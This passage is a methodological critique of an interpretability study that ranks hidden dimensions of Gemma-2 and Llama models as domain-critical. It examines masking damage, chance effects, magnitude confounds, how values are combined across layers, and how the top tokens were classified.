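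The real data include cases like B's. On two mathematics questions for which Roh and colleagues list the top tokens, the highest values of dimension 1046 are only 8.8 and 0.4, so its high score must come largely from negative values. A single token can also raise a score. On one biology question, dimension 535 reaches 932 on the marker that opens the text and at most 15.2 on any other token. In a text of 150 tokens, that marker alone adds 6.2 to the average.

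Roh and colleagues take the 100 dimensions with the highest s_j and call them domain-critical. To validate the choice, they check how many of the most damaging dimensions from the masking search are among those 100. On average over the subjects, the 100 include 94.91% of the five most damaging dimensions, 89.39% of the top ten, and 78.88% of the top twenty. Drawing 100 of the 2,304 dimensions at random would include about 4.3% on average.

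This is a strong result for a method that needs only one pass over 50 questions, though the test is lenient. It allows 100 candidates for ten targets, so about ninety have no target to match. Roh and colleagues also exclude dimensions that tie at the cutoff. With 50 questions, losses come in steps of 2 points, so ties must be common, and excluding them favours the clearer cases.

The "domain-critical" dimensions are also less specific to a domain than the label suggests. When dimensions are ranked by s_j, biology and mathematics share eight of their top ten, and dimension 334 ranks first in both. The other two are 682 and 2106 for biology, and 987 and 1046 for mathematics. The language study has the same problem to a lesser degree. In its version without English sentences, Chinese and Japanese share 193 of their 400 dimensions, and French and Japanese share 88, compared with 39 expected by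 chance.

### How much of the damage is luck

Each subject has 50 evaluation questions, so one question is worth 2 points. Rerunning the masked model would give the same answers, but a different 50 questions would give a different loss, and the masking search picks the largest of 2,304 such losses. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) explain in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that the candidate with the most extreme result in a sample probably got it partly by luck, so the result overstates the candidate's true performance. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls the underlying error circular analysis, or "double dipping", which means using the same data to select something and then to measure it.

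Small disturbances can change a model's answers for no interesting reason. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compressed Llama 2 and Yi models by storing their numbers at lower precision. Accuracy usually moved by less than 1 point, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Most of these switches happened when the model's two best options were nearly tied. Wrong answers changed more often than right ones, so the gains roughly matched the losses.

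One can work out what luck alone would do to the masking search. Suppose that masking a dimension never has any real effect, but switches one answer in 200 between right and wrong, with either direction equally likely. That is far less disturbance than compression causes. Treating the 2,304 dimensions as independent, the expected losses at the top of a list sorted by damage are in the third column:

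| Position in list | Gemma, sorted by damage | Luck alone | Gemma, sorted by s_j | Qwen, sorted by damage | Qwen, sorted by s_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.56 | 4.9 | 11.40 | 51.33 | 37.55 |
| 2 | 9.72 | 4.2 | 5.23 | 34.63 | 49.91 |
| 5 | 5.82 | 4.0 | 3.37 | 9.86 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 4.14 | 3.8 | 3.37 | 4.32 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 0.73 |

For Gemma, chance could account for a third of the loss in first place, about two thirds in fifth, and nearly all of it in tenth and hundredth. But the assumed rate of switching may be too high. It implies that masking would *raise* accuracy by 2 points or more for about 240 dimensions, while Roh and colleagues report gains of that size at only 38 positions in their averaged list and losses of that size at 180. If chance produces gains and losses about equally, many of the small losses are real, but we can't tell which ones from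 the sorted list.

The usual remedy is to choose dimensions with one set of data and measure them with another. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that this splitting, known as cross-fitting, reduces the bias best when the candidates are close together, as most dimensions are here. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang had a similar problem in *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), where they put pseudo-words in front of benchmark questions. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks, but some questions became harder and others easier. They wanted to measure the loss on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, but selecting that tenth creates an apparent loss even if the pseudo-words have no effect. So they simulated comparisons in which both sides came from runs without pseudo-words, and subtracted the apparent loss they measured there. As a further check, they ranked the questions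 with some runs and measured the loss with others.

Roh and colleagues could have sorted the dimensions by damage on the identification questions and then measured the damage on the evaluation questions. They did not, but their validation of s_j does much the same job. The score uses only activations, from the identification questions, so it has no way of favouring dimensions that happened to do badly on the evaluation questions. The losses in the table's s_j columns are therefore free of this bias. (The 5.23 in Gemma's column appears under rank 2 in one of their tables and rank 3 in another.)

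These losses are also fairly precise, because they are averages over 57 × 50 = 2,850 questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, because both answer the same easy and hard ones. If masking changes 5% of the answers, the standard error of such a comparison is roughly √(0.05/2850), or 0.4 points. For a single subject it is √(0.05/50), or 3.2 points, which may be too low. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the standard formulas tend to give error bars that are too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

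The largest effects are real. Removing one dimension from Gemma lowers its score by about 11 points on average, and removing any of several others lowers it by 3 to 5. Qwen has two dimensions without which it can barely do the test. Gemma's largest drop in abstract algebra, 26 points, is a net change of 13 questions, which is also far too many to be due to chance. The drops are close to the noise by the hundredth-ranked dimension in Gemma and the fifth in Qwen. A drop of 2 or 4 points in one subject is too small to support a claim about that subject.

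The recall of 89.39% is further evidence that most of the dimensions on the damaging list didn't get there by chance. A dimension that got into the ten most damaging by chance should be among the 100 largest only 4.3% of the time, so at most about one in nine of the listed dimensions got there that way. This estimate assumes that large dimensions are no more likely than small ones to be listed by chance, which may not be true. Masking a large dimension disturbs more answers, so it is more likely to land at either extreme of the list by chance.

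### Whether size alone explains the damage

Replacing 115 with zero is a much bigger change than replacing 1 with zero. The overlap between dimensions with large values and dimensions that do damage when zeroed might therefore show only that bigger changes do more harm, whatever the dimension represents.

Normalisation makes the disturbance worse. A vector with 2,303 entries of size 1 and one of size 115 has a root mean square of about 2.6, and RMSNorm divides every entry by that number. Masking the large entry lowers the root mean square to 1, so all the other entries reach the next block about 2.6 times as large as before. The block could then fail because its entire input has the wrong scale. Qiu argues in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models* that a few persistently large dimensions serve to set this scale.

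In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's most extreme activations, at the layer where they first appear, with either zero or their average over a sample of other texts. In Gemma-2-2B, replacing them with zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.05 to 101.73, while using the average left it at 8.05. The model evidently needed large values in those places, but the values did not have to depend on the text. However, this experiment changed only a few values on a few tokens. The masking search removes a dimension from every token, so the dimension's other values could still matter.

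Size can't be the whole explanation either. In the larger Gemma-2-9B, zeroing the extreme values raised perplexity only from 6.38 to 7.09, and Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would be badly affected. *BERT Busters* (2021), an early study of outlier dimensions, attributes the damage to an interaction between large gains and biases in the same dimension, "rather than magnitude alone". Zhao and colleagues found that disabling four outlier dimensions out of 1,024 in the 11-billion-parameter T5 lowered its score by 14.7 points, while disabling four other dimensions made no significant difference. In Flan-T5-Large, a smaller related model trained to follow instructions, disabling four outlier dimensions lowered the score by only 0.16 points. The damage in Qwen doesn't closely follow size either, since disabling the second-largest dimension by s_j does more damage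 than disabling the largest, and disabling the fifth-largest does almost none.

Two more measurements would help settle how much of the damage in gemma-2-2b-it comes from the size of the masked dimensions. One is to replace each dimension with its average instead of zero, which keeps its usual size and removes only its variation. The other is to check whether large dimensions are also common among those whose masking raises accuracy, as they should be if they simply disturb more answers. Roh and colleagues report neither measurement, although they did find that masking an equally ranked dimension from another subject's list does less damage.

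### What each ranking selects for

A constant dimension, such as A in the invented table, can rank first by size in any subject. Masking it might ruin the model if later layers depend on that constant, but a comparison between subjects would not select it. Dimension D could have a low average and differ clearly between subjects, yet masking it could have little effect on accuracy.

The three methods therefore measure different things. Size shows which dimensions are far from zero on a set of texts. Damage shows which dimensions the model needs to answer a set of questions. It can miss a dimension that tracks a topic, because the model may also hold the same information elsewhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work in which removing a component changed little because other pathways compensated. Contrast shows which dimensions behave differently in two sets of texts,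 which is closest to what someone looking for a meaning wants to know.

For gemma-2-2b-it, combining size and contrast works better than using either alone. Of the four dimensions that appear in only one of the two top-ten lists, three (682, 987 and 1046) also stand out in the three-standard-deviation comparison. The fourth is 2106, the candidate for cell biology terms. The contrast is a matter of degree, since dimension 1046 has a variance of 92.03 on high school mathematics but still varies considerably on high school biology, at 59.70.

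A contrast can also pick up the wrong difference. Mathematics questions contain more digits and brackets than biology questions, and often have shorter answers, so a dimension that separates the two subjects might be responding to any of these. Even an untrained network would show some separation. Its embeddings are random, but each token keeps the same one throughout, so texts full of digits have a different average vector from texts without them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that, without correction for the number of comparisons, some components of the activations in a randomly initialised BERT, an early transformer, correlated with whether film reviews were positive or negative. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights and comparing the results. Roh and colleagues report no such comparison, so it is unclear how many dimensions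 would separate mathematics from biology in an untrained model.

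## Combining a dimension's values across layers

Even after an investigator has chosen a dimension, each token still has 26 values for it in gemma-2-2b-it, one per layer. A list of top tokens needs a single number per token, and Roh and colleagues use the plain average:

```
a(t, j) = (1/L) Σ_l h(l, t, j)
```

Here h and L mean the same as in the score s_j. That score takes an absolute value at each layer, whereas this average keeps the sign of each value. A dimension with a value of 10 in the lower half of the model and −10 in the upper half on every token would have a high s_j but an a(t, j) of zero.

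The stream is a running sum, so the average can also be written in terms of what each layer adds. Let u(i) be the amount that layer i adds to dimension j, and h(0) the token's embedding entry. Then

```
a(t, j) = h(0) + Σ_i [(L − i + 1)/L] · u(i)
```

In a model with 26 layers, the average of a dimension's values across layers includes the embedding and the first layer's addition in full, 54% of the 13th layer's addition, and 4% of the last layer's. Information added near the top of the model therefore barely affects the average, unless the late additions are much larger than the early ones.

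The rule assumes that dimension j plays the same role in every layer and that a value of 10 means as much at layer 3 as at layer 23.

### Whether a dimension keeps its role

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed single hidden dimensions through Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, before every attention block and every MLP block, which gave 64 readings per dimension for each passage. For each dimension, they correlated neighbouring readings across the passages. The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. Most dimensions also kept their sign while growing in magnitude. Fernando and Guitchounts mention similar preliminary results for Gemma 2 but don't show the data.

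This supports averaging over neighbouring layers more strongly than averaging over all of them. If each block's addition is unrelated to what the dimension already holds, the correlation between the first and last readings is the product of the 63 correlations between neighbours. That product is only 0.04 if each neighbouring pair correlates at 0.95, and 0.53 if each pair correlates at 0.99.

A random direction in the stream should show much the same continuity as a single dimension, because the value along any fixed direction is a running sum. Fernando and Guitchounts, however, call the continuity unexpected because the stream has no privileged basis. The correlations are a reason to follow one index from layer to layer, but they don't show whether that index is a better choice than another direction.

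Fernando and Guitchounts also found that mutual information between neighbouring readings fell sharply in the early layers, while the correlations rose. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, including through nonlinear relationships. For two normally distributed variables, it has to rise with the correlation, from 0.51 at a correlation of 0.8 to 1.16 at 0.95. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the model moves from complex nonlinear relationships to simpler linear ones, but the fall may instead come from how they calculated mutual information. Their printed formula sums probability densities without multiplying by the grid spacing, and densities shrink as values spread out. If their code does the same, the estimate would fall simply because activations grow with depth.

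The best evidence that content moves comes from *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024). A sparse autoencoder (SAE) normally learns its directions from one layer, but Lawson, Farnik and colleagues trained a single SAE on the vectors from every layer, mostly in Pythia models. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual stream is supposed to preserve information. For a single token, however, most features were active at only one layer, and the layer at which a given feature was active often differed between tokens.

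Lawson and colleagues measured the variance of the layer at which a feature is active. Over many tokens, one feature's variance was between 54% and 88% of the variance for all features together. For a single token, it was only about 1% to 10% of that feature's variance over many tokens. To test whether features persist while the model's axes shift from layer to layer, they used a tuned lens, a learned transformation that translates each layer's vectors into the coordinates of the last layer. With the lens, features spread over somewhat more layers for a single token, but the overall pattern was similar.

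Part of the effect could come from the autoencoder. It rescaled the vectors to a common size and kept only the 32 strongest features of each. A feature with constant strength in the stream would shrink relative to everything added later, and could drop out of the top 32 while still present. The method also worked less well on Gemma, the model family that matters most here. Replacing activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the loss by 1.48 in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.40 to 0.57 in the Pythia models.

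In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) predicted each selected layer's vector from an earlier layer's vector, using a fitted matrix and a constant. The predictions captured much of the variation in Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B, though in Gemma they got worse as the gap between layers grew from four to eight. But a matrix can move content from one dimension to another, so good predictions don't show that dimension 1046 at layer 10 predicts dimension 1046 at layer 18.

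A few dimensions have a stable role in the weights. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) reports that dimension 1512 of LLaMA-2 and dimension 3840 of LLaMA-1 are outliers at all 32 layers in the matrix that writes the attention output. Dimension 2533 of LLaMA-2-7B is an outlier at every layer in the matrix that forms attention queries. Such dimensions are rare, though: only 33 of LLaMA-2's dimensions were outliers in the query matrix at three or more layers, and 52 in the key matrix. This is good evidence that extreme dimensions can have a stable role, but it doesn't apply to a moderate one like 1046.

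Averaging a dimension's values over all layers is a reasonable first step, but it could mix different uses of that dimension. Checking for this requires comparing the token lists from different layers.

### Layers of different sizes

Vectors usually get longer with depth, as Lawson and colleagues also found, so the later layers can determine the order of an average. Take two tokens and a model with three layers, whose typical activation sizes are 3, 6 and 60:

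| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A, raw | 2 | 4 | 60 | 22 |
| Token B, raw | 9 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| Token A, divided by typical size | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Token B, divided by typical size | 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.75 |

Token A has the higher raw average, although its value does not exceed the typical size at any layer. Token B's value is two to three times the typical size at two of the three layers, so Token B ranks higher when each value is divided by the typical size at its layer.

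Relative size is closer to what each block uses, because the block reads a normalised vector. An entry of 15 has far less influence on the next block's input if the other entries are near 60 than if they are near 3. The raw value still matters for measuring how much of something has accumulated in the residual stream.

Gemma-2 normalises each block's output as well as its input, so growth should be milder than in the example. *Peri-LN* (2025) studies this design as a way to limit large activations. If the gains are bounded, each block can add at most a fixed amount. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that in this design the average size of the entries grows at most linearly with depth and their variance at most quadratically. The more common design, which normalises only the inputs, has no such limit.

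Even linear growth weights the average toward the upper layers. If typical size rose in equal steps from 1 at the first layer to 26 at the last, the upper 13 layers would supply 74% of the total. If it rose with the square root of depth, as it would if the blocks' additions were unrelated to one another, those layers would supply about 64%. Roh and colleagues report only the averaged values for their tokens, so it is unclear how much the upper layers of gemma-2-2b-it contribute to those averages.

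### When the highest values are negative

The mismatch between s_j and a(t, j) also causes problems when a dimension is negative on most tokens, because a list sorted from highest to lowest will start with the tokens where the dimension is closest to zero.

Dimension 1393 ranks second by s_j in both high school biology and high school mathematics. On a biology question about cellular respiration, its highest value is 40.6, on the marker that opens the text. The next is −11.3, followed by −17.4 on a question mark, and the tenth is −30.4 on "character". Apart from the opening marker, these ten tokens are the ones where the dimension's values are smallest in magnitude. Its high rank comes from the tokens with the most negative values, which Roh and colleagues don't print.

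The problem also affects dimension 1046, the supposed mathematics detector. On a question about the area of a triangle, only one of its ten highest values is positive. Many of those ten tokens are digits, which Roh and colleagues take as confirmation that the dimension processes quantitative information. They could be right, since a dimension that usually sits at −20 and rises to 0 on digits does separate digits from other tokens. But the dimension might instead respond to some property of ordinary words by going strongly negative, and digits would then rank highest only because they lack that property. The ten highest tokens would be the same in both cases, but the lowest tokens would help to distinguish them.

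Dimension 682 is a similar case. It stood out in biology in the comparison with mathematics, but its top tokens on the respiration question, after the opening marker, are "with" at 5.2, "100" at 1.0 and "single" at 0.6, none of which is a biology term. If this dimension is related to biology, the evidence is probably among its negative values.

There is also no general reason to prefer a dimension's positive end. By Sweeney's result on reordering and sign flips, reversing the dimension's sign throughout the weights would make its highest tokens its lowest without changing the model's output. An investigator should therefore list tokens from both ends, and preferably some from the middle for comparison.

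### A large constant offset

Dimension 334 has the opposite problem, since it is strongly positive on nearly every token. In a biology question about lipids, its value is 148.3 on "lipids", 120.8 on "the" and 116.0 on a question mark, so "lipids" is only 23% above "the".

A more sensible measure is the distance from the dimension's average magnitude, which is 115.16 on biology questions. That distance is about 33 for "lipids" and 6 for "the". However, the opening marker inflates the average with its value of 2,044. In a text of 150 tokens, leaving the marker out would lower the average to about 102 and increase the distances to 46 and 19. "Lipids" would still be above "the", but the ratio of their distances would fall from more than five to less than three.

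Centring, or subtracting the average, does not change the order of the tokens from highest to lowest, because every token loses the same amount. This holds even if a separate average is subtracted at each layer before the layers are combined. Centring does change how large the differences look and which tokens come first when sorted by absolute value. It would also change which dimensions get selected, since a dimension with a value near 115 on every kind of text would no longer score high for that constant value.

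### Standardising each layer

Standardising also divides by the spread. At each layer, one computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the dimension over a collection of texts, and then averages the standardised values:

```
z(l, t, j) = [h(l, t, j) − μ(l, j)] / σ(l, j)

combined value = (1/L) Σ_l z(l, t, j)
```

Standardising a dimension's values within each layer before averaging across layers can change the order of the tokens, because it gives less weight to layers where the dimension varies widely. Standardising once, after averaging the raw values, does not change the order given by the raw averages.

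Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used the same formula to deal with "rogue dimensions", which have averages far from zero and very high variance. In the last layer of XLNet, an older language model, one dimension averaged 180 while the others averaged about −0.08. In two of the model's layers, a single dimension accounted for over 99% of the average similarity between two random tokens.

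They tested several corrections by checking how well similarities between word vectors matched human ratings. Standardising worked best overall and helped in all layers of the four models they studied except some early layers of BERT. Centring alone helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few dimensions still had enormous variance. Replacing each vector's entries with their ranks helped everywhere, though often by less. Researchers still standardise. For example, in *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divided each dimension by its standard deviation before separating what a word's vectors share across contexts from what is specific to its use as a noun or verb.

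These studies compare whole vectors, where one dimension with very large values can dominate the comparison. They are good evidence for standardising when comparing dimensions with one another, but they don't test whether standardising gives more meaningful token lists for a single dimension.

Standardising gives a dimension that barely moves the same spread as one that moves a lot, so its noise can look like a strong response. The result also depends on the reference texts. Dimension 1046 varies more on mathematics than on biology, so a value 20 above the mean is 2.1 standard deviations above it using the standard deviation from mathematics texts, and 2.6 using the one from biology texts. Subtracting a mean taken from mathematics texts would also remove whatever the dimension does on mathematics in general. A mixed collection of texts avoids this.

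The opening marker can badly distort the calculation. In a 150-token text, its value of 2,044 on dimension 334 alone would raise the standard deviation to about 157, leaving "lipids" only 0.2 standard deviations above average. Roh and colleagues exclude special tokens from their analysis of whole datasets, which removes the marker. But the word "The" right after it has a value of about 326 in all four of their example questions, more than twice that of "lipids", so it is safer to drop the first few positions.

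### Choosing a rule

The best rule depends on what the investigator wants to know:

| Rule | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | A quick look, when the layers give similar lists | Layers with large values determine the order |
| One layer at a time | Finding out what a particular block reads, or whether content moves | Picking the layer with the nicest tokens |
| Average after dividing each layer by its typical size | Weighting layers equally without equalising the dimensions | A few huge values distort the typical size |
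| Average of standardised values | Comparing dimensions that differ in offset and spread | Noise in nearly constant dimensions looks important |
| Maximum of standardised values | Finding activity that lasts only a few layers | Chance peaks |

The third rule resembles what Poduval and colleagues do before training their autoencoders, when they divide each layer's data by its root mean square. Every dimension at a layer gets the same divisor, so a dimension ten times as large as another stays ten times as large. The root mean square is also sensitive to the opening marker. If the value of 2,044 occurred at one layer of a 150-token text, that layer's root mean square would be about 3.5 even if every other entry were zero.

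The choice between an average and a maximum depends on how many layers a response lasts. A token that is 4 standard deviations above the mean at three layers and at the mean in the other 23 has an average of 0.46, lower than that of a token that is 0.5 above the mean at every layer. The maximum ranks the first token higher, which is preferable if features are active as briefly as Lawson and colleagues found. But a maximum over many layers can also be high by chance. The largest of 26 independent standard normal values is about 2 on average, so a score of 2 would be unremarkable. The true figure is lower because neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, and one can estimate it from ordinary text. A maximum also misses negative responses, so it needs a matching minimum.

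The most useful check for dimension 1046 would be to choose several layers spread through the model before looking at any tokens, centre the dimension's values, and list the tokens with the highest and lowest values at each layer. If digits and operators are at the same end of most lists, the plain average was not misleading. If they appear only in the upper layers, or only at the end nearest zero, "responds to mathematics" is too simple a description of the dimension.

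## Reading the tokens with the highest values

Once every token has a single value for a dimension, an investigator can sort the tokens by that value and look for what the highest ones have in common. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Collect text that contains what the dimension might respond to, and plenty that it should ignore.
2. Run the model on the text, compute each token's value and sort the tokens.
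3. Read the top tokens together with the words around them. "Cell" could come from a biology question or from one about spreadsheets.
4. Assign the tokens to classes, such as numbers or biology terms, and count them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for tokens with middling and low values.

The choice of text limits what researchers can find. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that a biased dataset can produce misleading explanations even when the top examples are real text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text. Roh and colleagues used multiple-choice exam questions, so they would miss a dimension that responds to recipes but easily notice one that responds to the exam format.

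Researchers rarely read the whole list. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses a baseline procedure that stores the 1,000 highest activations and draws 15 at random, so that the examples don't all come from the very top. According to *Circuit Insights*, earlier work found little benefit in using more than five to ten top examples. That may be enough to suggest a description, but it is too few to estimate how often the description fits, since each token in a list of ten changes the estimate by 10 percentage points.

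Roh and colleagues listed the ten tokens with the highest values for each of four individual questions. For whole subjects, they took the 100 highest tokens, used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify them, and counted how many fell into each class.

### Readings for gemma-2-2b-it

Dimension 2106 has the most specific reading. On a question about cellular respiration, the ten tokens with the highest values include "ATP" three times, "phosphorylation" twice, and "NAD". On a question about lipids, they include "acids", "glycerol" and "fatty".

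Dimension 1046 seems to respond to numbers and operators. On a question about the tens digits of five integers, eight of the ten tokens with the highest values are digits, though many of the top values are near or below zero, which complicates the interpretation. The words "integers", "probability" and "digit" appear in the question but not in the top ten, so "numbers" describes this dimension better than "mathematics".

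If we ignore the opening marker and the word "The" after it, dimension 334 is highest on topic words. The words are "biology", "Krebs" and "cellular" in the question about respiration, and "mathematics" and "probability" in the question about integers. Roh and colleagues conclude that the dimension marks both the subject and the specific topic.

Of the other two dimensions, 1068 responds to function words such as "the", "is" and "to" rather than to a topic. Roh and colleagues list ten tokens for it on each of two biology and two mathematics questions, and all 40 are function words. They interpret dimension 1645 as tracking the test's instructions and format, because it is highest on "Answer", "questions" and "must".

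For three of these dimensions, they also report the classes of the 100 highest tokens in each subject:

| Dimension | Reading | Biology text | Mathematics text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 334 | Topic words | 84% biology terms | 53% mathematics terms, 43% general words |
| 2106 | Biology terms | 73% biology terms, 19% general words | 54% general words |
| 1046 | Numbers and operators | 44% general words | 34% numbers, 19% variables |

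Dimension 334 behaves similarly in two more subjects, with 64% chemistry terms in chemistry questions and 44% computing terms in computer science questions.

The apparent meaning of two other dimensions depends on the subject of the questions. In computer science, dimension 1807 has high values on code, with 27% computing terms and 33% punctuation. In biology and mathematics, its top tokens are "Answer", "answers", "questions" and line breaks. A single description, such as "layout and structure", might cover both lists, but nobody would infer it from the computer science questions alone. Dimension 987 was more active in mathematics than in biology, but in chemistry it has high values on chemical terms such as "sulfuric" and "iodine". Roh and colleagues describe it as a detector of chemical entities.

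They say they chose their main examples to illustrate a variety of roles. The top ten lists for biology and mathematics contain twelve different dimensions between them, and the paper assigns a role to seven. Some of the other five may also be readable. For example, dimension 1570 is high on content words such as "phase", "production" and "triangle", roughly the opposite of dimension 1068. But dimension 535 has a mixed list that includes "molecules", "is", "states" and "because". The readings show that some large dimensions have coherent top tokens, but not how many do.

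### Two larger models

Roh and colleagues repeated the analysis on Gemma-2-9b-it, a larger model of the same family, and on Llama-3.1-8b-it from Meta:

| Model | Dimension | Top 100 tokens in its own subject | Top 100 tokens in the other subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 3033 | 64% biology terms | 51% general words, 18% variables |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 2685 | 73% numbers | 55% general words |
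| Llama-3.1-8b-it | 3516 | 33% biology terms | Not given |
| Llama-3.1-8b-it | 1298 | 42% numbers, 19% grammar | Not given |

The paper describes two more dimensions of the larger Gemma only by example. Dimension 79 has high values on words such as "lipids" and "vaccination", and dimension 1132 on digits and quantitative words such as "width". In Llama, dimension 4055 ranks fifth in both subjects and has high values on "mathematics" and "biology", much like dimension 334 in the small Gemma.

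The Gemma-2-9b-it results are about as strong as those for the smaller model, and the numbers dimension is much clearer than dimension 1046. The Llama results are weaker. Dimensions 3516 and 1298 rank only 13th and 14th by average size in their subjects, so the investigators had to look further down the list, and two-thirds of the top tokens for the "biology" dimension are not biology terms. The classes are also questionable. Roh and colleagues give the LaTeX command for a fraction as an example of the 19% "grammar" tokens, although their grammar classes cover only articles, auxiliary verbs and question words.

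### The missing base rate

Whether 73% is high depends on how common biology terms are in the text. Roh and colleagues don't report the share of biology terms among all tokens in the questions or among the top 100 tokens of a randomly chosen dimension. They could have calculated the first share with almost no extra work, because GPT-4o-mini had already classified every distinct token.

As a rough estimate of the base rate, 15 of the 75 words in the lipids question and its instructions are clearly biology terms, or 20%. If that is typical, 73% is between three and four times the base rate, and the reading of dimension 2106 still holds. The reading of dimension 1046 is less secure. Gemma splits numbers into single digits, and by a rough count one in five tokens in the two printed mathematics questions is a digit, so the reported 34% is less than twice the base rate. For dimension 2685 in the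 larger Gemma, 73% would be well above a similar base rate.

The printed lists also allow a rough comparison between dimensions. On the lipids question, eight of the ten highest tokens for dimension 2106 are clear biology terms or fragments of them, while none of the other nine listed dimensions has more than three. The base rate alone cannot explain this difference, because all ten dimensions were read on the same text. But these are ten hand-picked tokens from one question, and the other nine dimensions are also unusual, since they are among the largest in the model.

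A proper base rate would have to come from the same classifier, because its instructions favour the result that Roh and colleagues were looking for. GPT-4o-mini received each token without its context, with instructions to prefer the subject's own classes wherever they were relevant, even for word fragments. This preference raises the share of biology terms for every dimension, including random ones. For example, "Roots" is one of the top tokens for dimension 2106 in biology, but it could equally be a mathematics term. The "variable" class also covers both algebraic variables and the letters A to D that label the answers, so some of the 19% for dimension 1046 may be answer labels.

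A base rate would still not show whether the description is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that responds to pets. They test it on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and it is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Description | Share of active pictures that match | Share of matching pictures that are active | Overlap |
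|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Roh and colleagues use the first measure, which gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet". Making a description broader can never lower this score. "Technical noun" would fit the top tokens of dimension 2106 at least as well as "biology term", and would also cover "solid", which appears in the dimension's list for the lipids question. The second measure gives "dog" a perfect score, even though that description is too narrow. The overlap, which divides the number of pictures that are both active and matching by the number that are either, penalises descriptions that are too broad or too narrow.

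Oikarinen and colleagues put 18 measures through two tests. They removed half of the correct labels at random, or added extra ones, and checked whether the score fell. Only five measures passed both tests, including the overlap and the ordinary correlation between activation and label.

Such a measure requires labels for tokens on which the dimension is low as well as high, which can be expensive when people do the labelling. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that rating every image in their dataset for one explanation of one neuron would cost about $600. They reduced the number of ratings about thirtyfold by sampling more heavily from images likely to affect the correlation and then correcting for the uneven sampling. Gemma's tokens already have labels, so an investigator could compute the correlation over all of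 them.

### Comparing one subject with another

Roh and colleagues treat the change between subjects as evidence that the dimensions are specialised. In biology text, 73% of the top tokens for dimension 2106 are biology terms, but in mathematics text 54% are general words. But mathematics questions contain hardly any biology terms, so the top 100 for even a perfect biology detector would have to include other tokens. The shift to general words would therefore happen whether or not the dimension was specialised.

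The same applies to dimension 1046, which they say shows no domain specificity in biology because 44% of its top tokens there are general words. If the biology questions contained only 30 digits, a perfect digit detector would have at most 30% numbers in its top 100. A better test is whether the digits in the biology text rank above the other tokens. The options in the respiration question include "2 ATPs and 3 ATPs", so there are at least a few digits to check.

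Class shares also don't measure how high the values are. Dimension 2106 has a value of about 43 on "ATP". If it never went above 15 in mathematics text, that would be good evidence that it is specific to biology, but if it reached 43 on ordinary mathematical words, the description would be wrong. The variances help somewhat, since they show that the dimension's values spread out more in biology (80.48) than in mathematics (33.50). A simpler test would pool the questions from all subjects and rank every token together, so that biology terms are compared with digits, code and chemical names.

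### Agreement caused by a shared opening

Roh and colleagues also argue that the roles are robust because they stay the same across questions. Some of this agreement is automatic. A token's vector never depends on later tokens, so two texts that begin with the same words have identical vectors until they first differ.

All four printed questions open with the same sentence, up to the point where it names the subject as biology or mathematics. The instruction to respond with a single letter comes after that. The values for several tokens show where the texts diverge:

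| Dimension | Token | Position | Biology questions | Mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1645 | "questions" | Before the subject | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| 1645 | "about" | Before the subject | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| 334 | "school" | Before the subject | 131.3 | 131.3 |
| 1645 | "must" | After the subject | 45.3 | 43.3 |
| 1645 | "with" | After the subject | 47.0 | 45.7 |

The two biology questions also share the instruction, so seven of the ten tokens listed for dimension 1645 on the respiration question appear with the same values on the lipids question. A random direction or an untrained network would show the same agreement. The repeated values for "questions" are a single observation, printed four times.

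Tokens that come after the texts diverge are better evidence. "Answer" comes at the end of each question, after completely different text, yet its value on dimension 1645 stays between 49.4 and 52.5 in all four questions. All the tokens listed for dimension 2106, and all the digits listed for dimension 1046, come from the questions or their answer options. The change from "ATP" and "NAD" to "glycerol" and "fatty" is therefore evidence that dimension 2106 responds to a type of word and not just one word.

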